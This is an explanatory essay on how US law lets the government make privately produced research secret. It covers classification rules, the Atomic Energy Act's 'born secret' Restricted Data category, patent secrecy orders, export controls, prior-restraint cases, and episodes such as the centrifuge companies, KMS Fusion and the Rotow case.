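# State Secrecy over Private Science: Nuclear Ideas, Cryptography and AI Algorithms

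## When can a government make private research secret?

The US federal government uses classification to declare information secret and decide who may see it. Classification covers the government's own information, such as war plans, intelligence reports and designs for weapons it has paid for. Privately funded research by private people normally falls outside it, however dangerous the results might be. Since the 1940s, Congress and several federal agencies have tried to extend secrecy to private research in particular fields, first nuclear physics and later cryptography (the science of making and breaking codes). The question now is whether the government can also make secret the methods that companies use to build AI models. The answer depends on both the rules that give officials power over information and the First Amendment, which limits that power by protecting speech and the press.

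### Ordinary classification

The rules for ordinary classification come from a presidential order, not a statute. President Obama issued the current version, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009, and it has outlasted three changes of president. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the National Archives unit that oversees the system. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director still cited the order as the source of the rules.

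Only certain people can classify information for the first time: the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials who hold the power by written delegation. They classify information as Confidential if they expect that a leak would damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must not classify the information if there is serious doubt about whether it needs classifying.

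The information must also fall under one of eight broad subject headings, which include cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Basic research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified. Finally, the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it.

That last condition matters most for private science. Obama included it twice in the order, once among the conditions for classifying and again in the definitions. The definition of "information" covers only knowledge and documents with one of those ties to the government, so under a literal reading a private discovery does not count as information.

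Suppose three mathematicians at a private university, funded by a family foundation, find a fast way to factor very large numbers. Much of the world's encryption depends on that problem being hard. The US government could not classify the method, because it does not own or control it and did not commission it, and the mathematicians could post it online immediately. This is true even though cryptology is on the list of subjects the government may classify, and an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, could easily describe the damage that publication could do.

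If the Defense Department instead pays for the work under a contract, the team produces its result for the government. If its members believe that the result needs classifying, they must protect it and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The word "control" is probably the weak spot in this boundary, if it has one, because the order doesn't define it. An agency that receives a copy of the factoring paper controls that copy, but it is much harder to see how it would thereby control the copies on the authors' laptops. The order's sanctions suggest that nobody meant it to. They apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and they include reprimand, suspension and loss of access to secrets, which someone with no connection to the government doesn't have.

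### The instruments that reach further

Obama's order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, which works quite differently. The Act has its own category, Restricted Data, for nuclear information that it treats as secret until the government releases it. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, two features make this category unique. First, information that fits the definition is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide so. Second, the information can be secret even if the government does not own or control it.

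The criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, therefore applies to "whoever" has such data, lawfully or not. A conviction requires at least reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* is stricter for insiders. Present and former government employees, contractors and licensees commit an offence just by knowingly passing the data to someone not authorised to receive it.

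The government can also make research secret through the patent system, because an inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention to a federal office. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a defence agency that considers publication harmful to national security can have the patent office issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids disclosure. The government needs no property interest in the invention. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed without limit, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. The criminal penalties are in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Our three mathematicians can avoid these orders by never applying for a patent.

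*Export*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines exports to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A researcher may therefore need a licence to discuss controlled technology with a colleague who is a foreign person, even in the same laboratory.

The export rules have a large exemption, though. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* (2024), they mostly don't cover unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A manuscript submitted to a journal qualifies, and the regulation explicitly mentions algorithms. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

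This arrangement is strange as a form of secrecy, because a laboratory that publishes everything needs no licence, while a company that keeps a controlled method to itself has to watch which of its employees see it. *Publicly Available Information*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, also warns that falling outside the export rules does not release anyone from contracts, sponsor terms or other legal duties. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets heavy penalties for violations, and only the criminal ones require wilful conduct.

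The remaining arrangements depend on cooperation. In June 1940, out of concern about Germany, American physicists set up their own prepublication review for papers on nuclear fission. The government neither urged this nor took part. Quist recounts that a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit read the papers and sent sensitive ones only to a few researchers. The sensitive papers would eventually be published under their original dates, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

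The government has a firmer basis for restricting research through funding conditions, because the researcher has accepted them in exchange for money. These conditions can allow the government to review and block publication, or ban foreign participants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) discusses a researcher whose Department of Energy grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not break the export rules, but could lead to sanctions under other laws.

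Sometimes an agency simply asks a publisher to withhold material. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine did.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-secret statute | Anyone who has Restricted Data | The content fits the definition; the crime is disclosure with intent, or reason to believe, that it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | With intent: up to life in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both. With reason to believe: up to 10 years, $50,000, or both | U.S. Code |
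| Secrecy order | The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the order | A patent application that a defence agency thinks harmful to publish | Up to 2 years, $10,000, or both; possible loss of the patent application and of claims against the government | U.S. Code |
| Export licence | Anyone who exports controlled technology, including by sharing it with foreigners at home | Export without a required licence | Criminal: up to 20 years, $1 million, or both. Civil: $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater; loss of export rights | U.S. Code |
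| Voluntary prepublication review | Only those who agree to take part | An author or journal submits a manuscript | None for declining | Quist |
| Funding conditions | Those who accept the grant or contract | Terms written into the award | Administrative, civil or criminal sanctions, depending on the terms and other laws | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Informal request | Nobody | An official's concern | None for refusing the request itself | Quist |

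The voluntary measures in the table are not legally binding, but a request carries more weight when the agency making it has a statute it could use instead, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1950. Voluntary review can also have a small legal effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, research that someone submits to government review still counts as "intended to be published" when its release is consistent with the review and any resulting controls. An author who publishes over the reviewers' objections cannot rely on that provision, although the separate exemption for published material may still apply.

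### Prior restraint

If an author refuses to cooperate, the government can prosecute after publication or try to stop publication beforehand. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, and American courts are far more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. This is partly because a court ruling after publication can look at what the author wrote and what came of it, while a judge ruling in advance has to rely on predictions, often ones that only the government's experts can make.

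The leading early case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), concerned a newspaper rather than science or national security. J.M. Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that accused the mayor and the police chief, in viciously antisemitic terms, of taking orders from gangsters. A judge barred future issues under a Minnesota law that let courts shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, in the opinion excerpted in Princeton University's *Prior Restraint of Expression*, called the procedure "the essence of censorship". He wrote that abuses of press freedom should be punished after publication, for instance under the libel laws.

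Hughes did allow for exceptions, including obscenity, incitement to violence and, most relevant here, war. He wrote that nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". Government lawyers have relied on that sentence ever since, although it was an aside in a case about a scandal sheet.

It also fits science awkwardly. A sailing date is useless to the enemy once the ship has docked, and the navy can keep it secret because the navy chose it. A scientific method may stay useful for decades, so publishing it could do more harm. But someone in another country can find the same method independently, and then the restraint has achieved very little.

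The four dissenters defined prior restraint more narrowly. Justice Pierce Butler argued that it meant officials controlling publications in advance, as the old English licensers did, and that it did not include a court order against a newspaper with a record of defamation. Even under Butler's definition, a rule requiring scientists to get an official's permission before they publish looks like prior restraint.

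Forty years later the Court faced an actual claim of national security. In June 1971 *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* began publishing material from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration sued to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* the justices ruled six to three for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said little more than that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against it and that the government had not overcome it. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

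Later courts and lawyers adopted a test from Justice Potter Stewart. He was convinced that the administration was right about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Each word of that test makes the government's case harder to prove. "Surely" rules out harm that is only possible, and "direct" and "immediate" seem to exclude a long chain of events in which a foreign laboratory reads a paper, builds on it for several years and develops a weapon.

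On its face, the Pentagon Papers ruling favors private researchers. The government could not stop newspapers from printing its own leaked classified documents, so it should have a harder time stopping researchers from publishing their own work.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Stewart's test. Only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, so the test never had majority support. White also stressed that Congress had not authorised this kind of restraint, which left open what the Court would do if Congress had. Nuclear information is the most obvious area where Congress might have done so, and the government made that argument in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine, over its article on the hydrogen bomb.

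### People who signed and people who did not

The government is much more likely to win in court against people who have agreed to secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had agreed when he joined to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still ruled for the government, without hearing oral argument. Snepp had to hand over his earnings from the book and submit future manuscripts for review.

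Snepp lost even though the government conceded that his book contained no secrets, whereas the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case had secret documents and won. The Court ruled against Snepp because he had broken his agreement and his job had put him in a position of trust. The justices added in a footnote that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without an express agreement. The ruling therefore covers people who take on secret work, and it is hard to extend to anyone who happens to know something dangerous.

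The government's power to restrict publication by people who have signed an agreement is less clear when they may never have seen a secret or held a position of trust, as with a professor who accepts a grant with a publication clause. To silence mathematicians who have foundation money and have signed nothing, the government would need a statute that covers them and a court willing to enforce it. A technology company can employ both engineers who signed secrecy agreements to work on a government contract and colleagues who never did.

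## How did American law make nuclear information secret from the moment it is created?

The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, is the closest Congress has come to a secrecy law for people who have never signed a secrecy agreement. Physicists themselves had begun keeping a whole branch of their field secret a few years before the 1946 Act.

### The physicists' own censorship

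In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. By March 1939 other laboratories had measured the large amount of energy this fission released. They also found signs that each split freed two or three more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Many physicists realised that a bomb might be possible. Those who had come to America from Germany, Hungary and Italy were especially worried that the Nazis would build one first.

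Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, started asking colleagues to hold back their results in February 1939. Under his plan, as Quist describes it, scientists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had discovered what, but would ask the editors to delay publication. Most of the American and English physicists in the field were receptive, and the editors of the major journals agreed. But the plan could work only if every good laboratory took part, and it failed that year. Quist attributes the failure mainly to communication difficulties with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and partly to American scientists who saw no need for secrecy.

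Federal officials didn't want to censor scientists themselves. The government's advisory committee on uranium showed no interest in controlling information, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers that February, and in June Breit's review committee made the practice systematic.

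Probably the most important paper the physicists held back showed that carbon, in the form of graphite, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows down neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is a strong argument for scientific secrecy, but holding back the paper worked only because the Germans made a mistake, which nobody in America could have counted on.

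The lack of publications also revealed that the research was secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) includes the historian David Holloway's account of G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist. Early in 1942, Flyorov looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. The field's leading scientists no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

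The voluntary system became official in mid-1940, when a new federal research body led by civilian scientists took over the uranium work. It made its chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and told people only what they needed for their own tasks. Quist points out that scientific administrators introduced this compartmentalisation to convince the military that academics could keep secrets, although scientists later complained about it as an army habit. The Army took charge in 1942 and tightened the rules in the Manhattan Project, whose existence was itself secret. Quist suggests that this experience made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists than they would have before the war.

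### Why Congress defined secrecy by subject

After the war, the Manhattan Project's rules had to either end or gain a new legal basis. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a fierce debate about the future of scientific freedom in the months after Hiroshima. Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, of December 1945, largely took the scientists' side. It would have left "basic scientific information" free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". The first term covered results, and the second covered the techniques for achieving them. For example, the fact that one kind of uranium is good for bombs might be free, while a method of separating that kind from the rest could be secret.

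This line is hard to draw in nuclear physics. The carbon measurement was a basic result about an ordinary element, and also the most useful thing a reactor engineer could have learned in 1940.

McMahon's committee spent almost four months on the bill, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop even government employees from passing on military information by word of mouth, unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. The Act also did not cover information of military value that private individuals discovered for themselves.

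In April the committee dropped the distinction between science and technique. It renamed the information section, which became section 10 of the Act, from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and created the category of Restricted Data. Wellerstein calls the provision draconian in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on his blog, Restricted Data.

The committee defined the secret by its subject instead of asking officials to pick out the dangerous parts. The best account of why comes from Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, in a study that the House committee commissioned and printed. Hewlett thought the definition recognised the existing situation, in which everything on these subjects was secret and the only decision left was what to release. Congress was also giving the government a monopoly over the materials and the plants, so treating the knowledge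 the same way would have seemed natural. Quist adds that Congress thought atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable.

These reasons depend heavily on the circumstances of 1946, which the senators knew would change. Their report described the secrets as matters that other nations "can and will discover". The House of Representatives was more suspicious. Conservatives there called the bill a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and it survived one crucial vote by nine votes. President Truman signed it on August 1. Quist quotes two early commentators who compared the result to a tribe that builds a walled temple around an image of its war god, terrified that somebody might copy it.

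### The definition, clause by clause

By 1954 the Soviet Union had the bomb, American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share some of the technology with allies. Congress wrote a new Act that opened nuclear energy to private industry but kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

The definition begins with "all data concerning" and then lists three subjects. "All data" includes no exception for information from private sources. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, thinks most of the vagueness comes from "concerning", which can cover anything related to the subject.

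The first subject is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Weapons include prototypes and test devices. Design includes drawings, specifications and the research data behind them, and the Act defines research to include "theoretical analysis". A page of equations can therefore count as weapon design even if nobody has built anything.

The next clause covers the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only a little of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises the proportion. Bombs and many reactors use enriched uranium, so an enrichment method developed for the power industry can also fall under this clause.

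The last subject, the use of that material to produce energy, covers civilian reactors. A patent lawyer suggested deleting it in 1954, which would have limited the category to weapons and their ingredients, but Congress kept it.

Finally, the definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Unlike the rules for ordinary classification, it has no test of harm, so even a harmless fact about a reactor is secret until officials decide to release it. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor and was teaching nuclear physics at the University of Chicago, told a congressional committee in 1949 that he had a fair idea of what was secret but still avoided discussing atomic energy in class. He was afraid a student would ask a question he wasn't allowed to answer.

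### Release, crimes and injunctions

The Commission could release data if it thought publication posed no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test had been whether publication would adversely affect defence and security, and Quist regards the new wording as a deliberate shift towards openness. The Department of Energy now holds this power. According to Cheh, the Act gives officials no corresponding power to make information Restricted Data, because anything that meets the definition is Restricted Data already.

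Congress almost abandoned the born-secret rule in 1954, the only time it seriously reviewed it. One draft would have ended the secrecy of each item after three years unless the Commission renewed it. A later draft would have required the Commission to decide what to classify, as other agencies did. Assistant Attorney General J. Lee Rankin objected that prosecutors in spy trials would then have to prove that the Commission had classified the information properly, and might have to show the court its classification guides, some of which were secret. The committee went back to the automatic rule, apparently because of his objection.

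In 1954 the maximum penalty for communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation was death, if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had reason to believe that doing so would cause either result faced a lesser penalty. Acquiring the data and tampering with it are separate crimes, and both require intent.

The phrase "reason to believe" in the Atomic Energy Act should worry honest scientists. No court had interpreted it by 1980, so Cheh looked at nearly identical words in the Espionage Act. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that helping a foreign nation was enough, even without harm to the United States. On this reading, a physicist who publishes a discovery to benefit American science could be guilty if she knows it will also help other countries.

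The Attorney General can ask a court to forbid an act before it happens if the responsible agency believes it will violate the statute. When the act is publication, the court's order is a prior restraint, and the government can at least argue that Congress has authorised it. Congress had not done so in the Pentagon Papers case.

### A physicist's notebook

Suppose a physicist who has never had a government job, contract or security clearance thinks of a cheaper way to enrich uranium and writes it in a notebook at home. Under the government's interpretation of the law, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even though no official knows they exist. They qualify because they concern the production of special nuclear material and the government hasn't declassified them.

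She has committed no crime so far, because the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. In 1980, Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act does not prohibit mere possession either, and the committee concluded that private citizens do not have to submit such material for clearance. Quist, however, thinks that someone could create Restricted Data and then lose the right to keep it for lack of a security clearance.

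Under the patent sections of the Act, if her idea counts as an invention useful in producing special nuclear material, she must either apply for a patent or send the department a complete description within six months. She may therefore have to tell officials what is in her notebook, even though they can't make her hand it over for a secrecy review.

Now she explains the idea to a friend, an American engineer. The stricter offence for government employees and contractors does not apply to her. The general offence does, but a prosecutor would have to prove that she intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or had reason to believe the information would be used that way. This would be difficult to show from one conversation with a trusted friend, but easier if she sent the method to a journal that foreign laboratories read.

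The department hears about the paper before the journal prints it and writes to her that the method is Restricted Data and that publication would help countries that want a bomb. She now has reason to believe this, if only because the government has told her so. Cheh calls this kind of argument a Catch-22. If she still plans to publish, the Attorney General can ask for an injunction.

She might reply that her method is obvious, or useless for weapons. Under the Act, that is an argument for declassifying the method, which only officials can do. She may be unable to check how they have treated similar ideas, because some of the classification guides are secret.

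A 1998 regulation gave some protection to people who generate nuclear information privately. Their information could be classified as Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary personally decided so in writing. The department first used this procedure in 2001, for a laser method of enriching uranium. The rule is sensible, but it fits badly with the statute, because it is hard to see how information can be secret from the moment it is created if an official must first decide to classify it.

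### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

All of this holds only if "all data" includes data produced by private citizens. The Commission thought it did throughout its existence, from 1946 to 1975. Hewlett found that it applied the rule even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home", although it almost never used the words "born classified". The phrase came up in congressional hearings in 1953, when the Commission's director of classification said that reactor information was "'born' classified". At the same hearings, Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, complained that all atomic data was "born secret". He wanted it "born free", except for weapons data and anything else the Commission specifically decided to protect.

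James Newman and Byron Miller both worked on the 1946 Act, Newman as counsel to McMahon's committee and Miller as a member of its staff who helped to draft the bill. In a 1948 book, they wrote that it made no difference whether data came from a government laboratory or from a scientist's private research, because "the interdict covers them in either case". Newman was not praising the law's breadth. A year earlier, in the *Yale Law Journal*, he had described the category of restricted data as "sweepingly inclusive in scope".

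Other parts of the Act support this reading. One section lets officials remove information about foreign atomic programmes from the Restricted Data category, so the category must cover information from outside the American programme. Another provides for compensation if the government gives a foreign country Restricted Data based on someone else's patent application.

But the sections on access to Restricted Data are written as if the government had all of it. They cover whom contractors and licensees may show it to and which clearances are needed, but not people who might develop it independently. Cheh found almost nothing about private research in the reports and debates of either 1946 or 1954. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the senators in 1946 that a startling discovery in a college laboratory shouldn't necessarily be published. Cheh treats this as a general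 remark, unconnected to any provision.

The government's lawyers also had doubts. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He admitted that applying the law to such work would not be easy, and suggested that Congress could settle the question by adding a few words about the source of the information. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did not act on it.

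For the next decade the Commission could avoid the question, because it kept all work with Restricted Data under contracts and access agreements. Then private companies became interested in enriching uranium, and in 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation for privately generated Restricted Data.

Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, was not convinced. He thought that controlling private ideas would have been a drastic step, which Congress would have mentioned if it had meant to take it. He found that one of the sections the Commission relied on merely stated a policy, while others concerned contractors, licensees or data that people had received through authorised work. Franklin Parks, the Commission's expert on the subject, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that one had to read the information chapter as a whole and remember how badly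 Congress had wanted to protect the secret of the bomb. Hewlett concludes that Parks never really refuted Barrett.

The Commission published two versions of the regulation in 1967. New York City's bar association called the regulation's statutory support "fragile", and both the association and other critics objected on free-speech grounds. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for another study, and the regulation went no further.

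Most members of Congress probably gave private research no thought in 1946, whatever the committee's staff believed. They had less excuse in 1954, because Congress had by then had Clark's letter for seven years. Representative Carl Durham asked at a hearing about a physicist who had never dealt with the Commission or seen a secret document, and who wrote a newspaper article that officials might consider classified. Ruebhausen, testifying again, said the problem troubled him too. A law school dean asked in writing whether the category included data that private operators had not yet reported to the Commission. Congress then passed the definition again with minor changes and left the question to the courts.

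### How the category shrank

Congress had made almost all nuclear information secret and relied on officials to release it. The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947 and needed more than a year to release any substantial amount of information. It began with safe topics such as radiation instruments, particle accelerators and medical research. In August 1948 it declassified mathematics and most of the physical and biological sciences, but not work on fission, weapons or the elements above atomic number 90. Uranium is number 92 and plutonium 94, so reactor research stayed secret. A patent lawyer later told Congress that the Commission had released data in small amounts at first and then in large ones.

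The Commission could also release whole subjects. Its general manager, K. E. Fields, explained in 1956 that once it had released a subject, new work on that subject was no longer born secret. This matters more to researchers than the release of old documents, because it covers results that nobody has found yet. That year an expert panel recommended confining the born-secret rule to weapons, but the Commission said that the existing principles had not hindered it.

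Officials have reason to be slow about this. As Cheh points out, they cannot take back a secret released by mistake, but they can always reconsider one they have kept too long. In the early 1970s the Commission's policy was to open an area only if the chance of anything classified emerging from it was "essentially zero".

Still, a determined official can declassify a great deal. Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of bomb material and most of the secret research on laser fusion. In a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the Federation of American Scientists called this the biggest break in the subject's history since 1945, but acknowledged that O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors.

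The 1998 regulation listed 14 areas that officials should presume unclassified and six they should presume classified. It also let the department classify new information in an area it had already declassified, if that information was not yet widely known. Quist notes that people had previously understood declassification under the Act to be permanent.

Some information has also left the Restricted Data category but remains classified. Since 1954, officials have been able to move data on the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which the armed forces can handle with their ordinary clearances.

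Britain's Atomic Energy Act, also passed in 1946, was similar but narrower. The act made it a crime for anyone, inside or outside government, to pass on information about atomic energy plants and their processes without a minister's consent. This applied only if the person knew what the information described and the information related to an existing or proposed plant. The act probably would not have covered a physicist who wrote down a new idea with no plant in mind.

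## What happened to private researchers whose work fell under the nuclear rule?

The Atomic Energy Commission never settled whether the born-secret rule covered private work, but from 1960 on it kept encountering companies doing such work. It controlled them mostly through permits, contracts and requests. The Department of Energy, which later took over its secrecy powers, also had to deal with individuals who had no permit or contract to lose.

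### The centrifuge companies

In 1960 several American companies became interested in developing the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Until then private firms had mostly wanted information about power reactors, and the Commission had worried mainly about foreign competition. The centrifuge was more dangerous because a country might use it to make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants.

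The Commission felt unable to refuse outright. Richard Hewlett explains in his study for the House Committee on Government Operations that private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and that the US government wanted American firms to win the world market in nuclear technology.

Since 1955 companies had been able to apply for access permits, which let them see Restricted Data useful to their business if they followed the Commission's security rules. The staff proposed adding centrifuges to this scheme. A company with a permit would have to give the Commission all the technical data it produced, and license its inventions to the government in return for royalties.

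The staff immediately saw that this plan would miss companies that didn't want the Commission's secrets, since they wouldn't need a permit and so would have no obligations to it. In November 1960 they proposed applying the terms to everyone, although they admitted that the existing rules did not require companies to hand over privately owned information. Several companies objected to the published draft. The Commission responded by stating more explicitly that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The rule took effect in April 1961.

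Previously, a company had agreed to secrecy in exchange for access to the Commission's secrets. Now the Commission also claimed control over a company that used only its own ideas. That claim made sense only if those ideas were already Restricted Data, which, according to Hewlett, the Commission implied but did not state.

By 1963 the staff doubted that the permits covered enough. A few companies had contracts to develop and make nuclear devices abroad. Others were designing equipment for non-nuclear uses that could also help make bomb material. Many of the scientists and engineers involved had worked on secret Commission projects, so it must have been hard to tell which of their ideas were private.

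Meanwhile, the Commission's contractors had overtaken the private firms. In 1964 the Commission's staff proposed cutting off companies' access to government centrifuge data. The companies could have continued their own research under Part 26, the proposed regulation on privately generated Restricted Data that the Commission later abandoned.

The staff also considered banning private people from sharing or receiving secret centrifuge information at all. They rejected the ban partly to avoid a challenge, because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process and compensation.

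At first the industry put up little resistance. The Commission showed its draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the big electric utilities and equipment makers. The Forum's officials worried mainly about trade secrets, which companies would have to share with a Commission that had not always kept such information from their competitors. The staff changed the draft to meet these criticisms, and one member reported that the participants were "very much pleased". The Forum first complained in 1968 that nothing in the Act expressly authorised the regulation.

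The Commission eventually stopped the private research without using Part 26. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies that had started out with access permits to discontinue their centrifuge work, and that they complied. This was formally only a request, but a company that refused would still have needed a government licence to use its centrifuges to enrich uranium commercially.

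### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Commission about its work on fusion energy. KMS hoped to use powerful lasers to start fusion reactions in small pellets of fuel. Fusion fuel is not plutonium or enriched uranium, so the parts of the Restricted Data definition that cover those materials did not obviously apply. But the Commission considered the research born secret because it could also help people design hydrogen bombs.

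The commissioners had sent Part 26 for further study that January, so they had no regulation for such a case. They went back to a method from the 1950s, the no-fund contract, under which a company accepted the Commission's secrecy rules and received no money. KMS had to negotiate with the Commission to continue.

Contracts appealed to the Commission because they did not depend on what Congress had meant by "all data". A company that signed one was bound by its own promise, much as Frank Snepp was bound by his agreement with the CIA.

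The Commission's lawyers had criticised this method two years earlier, when some staff proposed it as a replacement for Part 26. The general counsel thought a regulation forcing private people to sign contracts would be "very unorthodox". Governments normally issue rules that apply to everyone, and negotiating with each company separately could mean treating similar companies differently. The lawyers warned that this could create its own First Amendment problems.

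It is also unclear how voluntary such a contract can be. If a company declined to sign, the agency would still consider the company's results secret and could threaten prosecution.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the company's fusion business, KMS Fusion, also had trouble with the patent system. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, he applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. Officials classified the application as Restricted Data, and in October the patent office put it under a secrecy order. The government declassified the application and lifted the order in 1974.

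The patent office still refused Brueckner a patent. It decided that his invention was useful only in an atomic weapon, and the Atomic Energy Act forbids patents on such inventions. This time the Department of Energy took his side. In June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals ruled for him because the pellets clearly had other uses.

Brueckner was one of many private inventors in this position. In 1980 the department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications, and the orders had lasted 11 years on average. Its patent staff could remember only one time in the previous 14 years when the department or its predecessors had sought an order on a private invention that did not contain Restricted Data.

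Few of these inventors seem to have asked the government's special compensation board for money. Only two of the 40 applications the board had considered since its creation included claims over secrecy orders. The board rejected one. The other applicant, who also made claims under the Atomic Energy Act, settled for $120,000 and gave the government all rights to the invention.

### A student in the public library

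In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a document on nuclear weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where the first atomic bombs were designed. He wrote a paper about it, and the Department of Energy classified the paper.

A year later he went back to the library on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union to see how much information about nuclear weapons was publicly available. He found another weapons document and copied it. A librarian watching him work discovered that officials had declassified the document by mistake.

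Rotow's case reflects badly on the born-secret rule, because the department was trying to control a student's account of material that the government had left where anyone could read it. Classifying the paper might keep it out of official publications, but Rotow could still remember what he had read.

The department also had much less power over Rotow than over the centrifuge companies, because he had no permit that it could withdraw. To convict him for circulating the paper, prosecutors would have to prove what he intended or had reason to believe. By 1980 the only reported prosecutions for communicating Restricted Data had involved espionage.

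Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor who added his own views to the House Committee on Government Operations report, thought that such a case against a private citizen would fail. He wrote that Justice Department and FBI witnesses had also said that convictions were unlikely. Some senior Energy Department officials disagreed and blamed the two agencies for not enforcing the law. They suspected that Rotow and others had relied on a leak from inside their department.

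At a hearing in March 1980, McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether its main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," but denied that this was a deliberate policy. Deliberate or not, a threat can work well against someone who cannot afford a lawyer or doesn't know how weak the government's case is.

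McCloskey was more worried about scientists who worked for the government. He listed nine people, six of them government employees, whose writings the department had classified although they believed in good faith that they were using published information. Government employees could be prosecuted under the stricter offence for insiders, and an accusation could ruin their careers even if it never reached a court.

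### SILEX and the present rule

The Department of Energy adopted a regulation covering privately generated Restricted Data on December 31, 1997, almost 30 years after the Commission had given up on Part 26. The new regulation, Part 1045, requires a written decision by the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary.

The laser method that the department classified in 2001 was SILEX, developed privately in Australia. According to Quist, the Secretary's decision of June 26 covered certain information about the process. The old wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), also required the department to publish a notice that protected both national security and the private party's interests.

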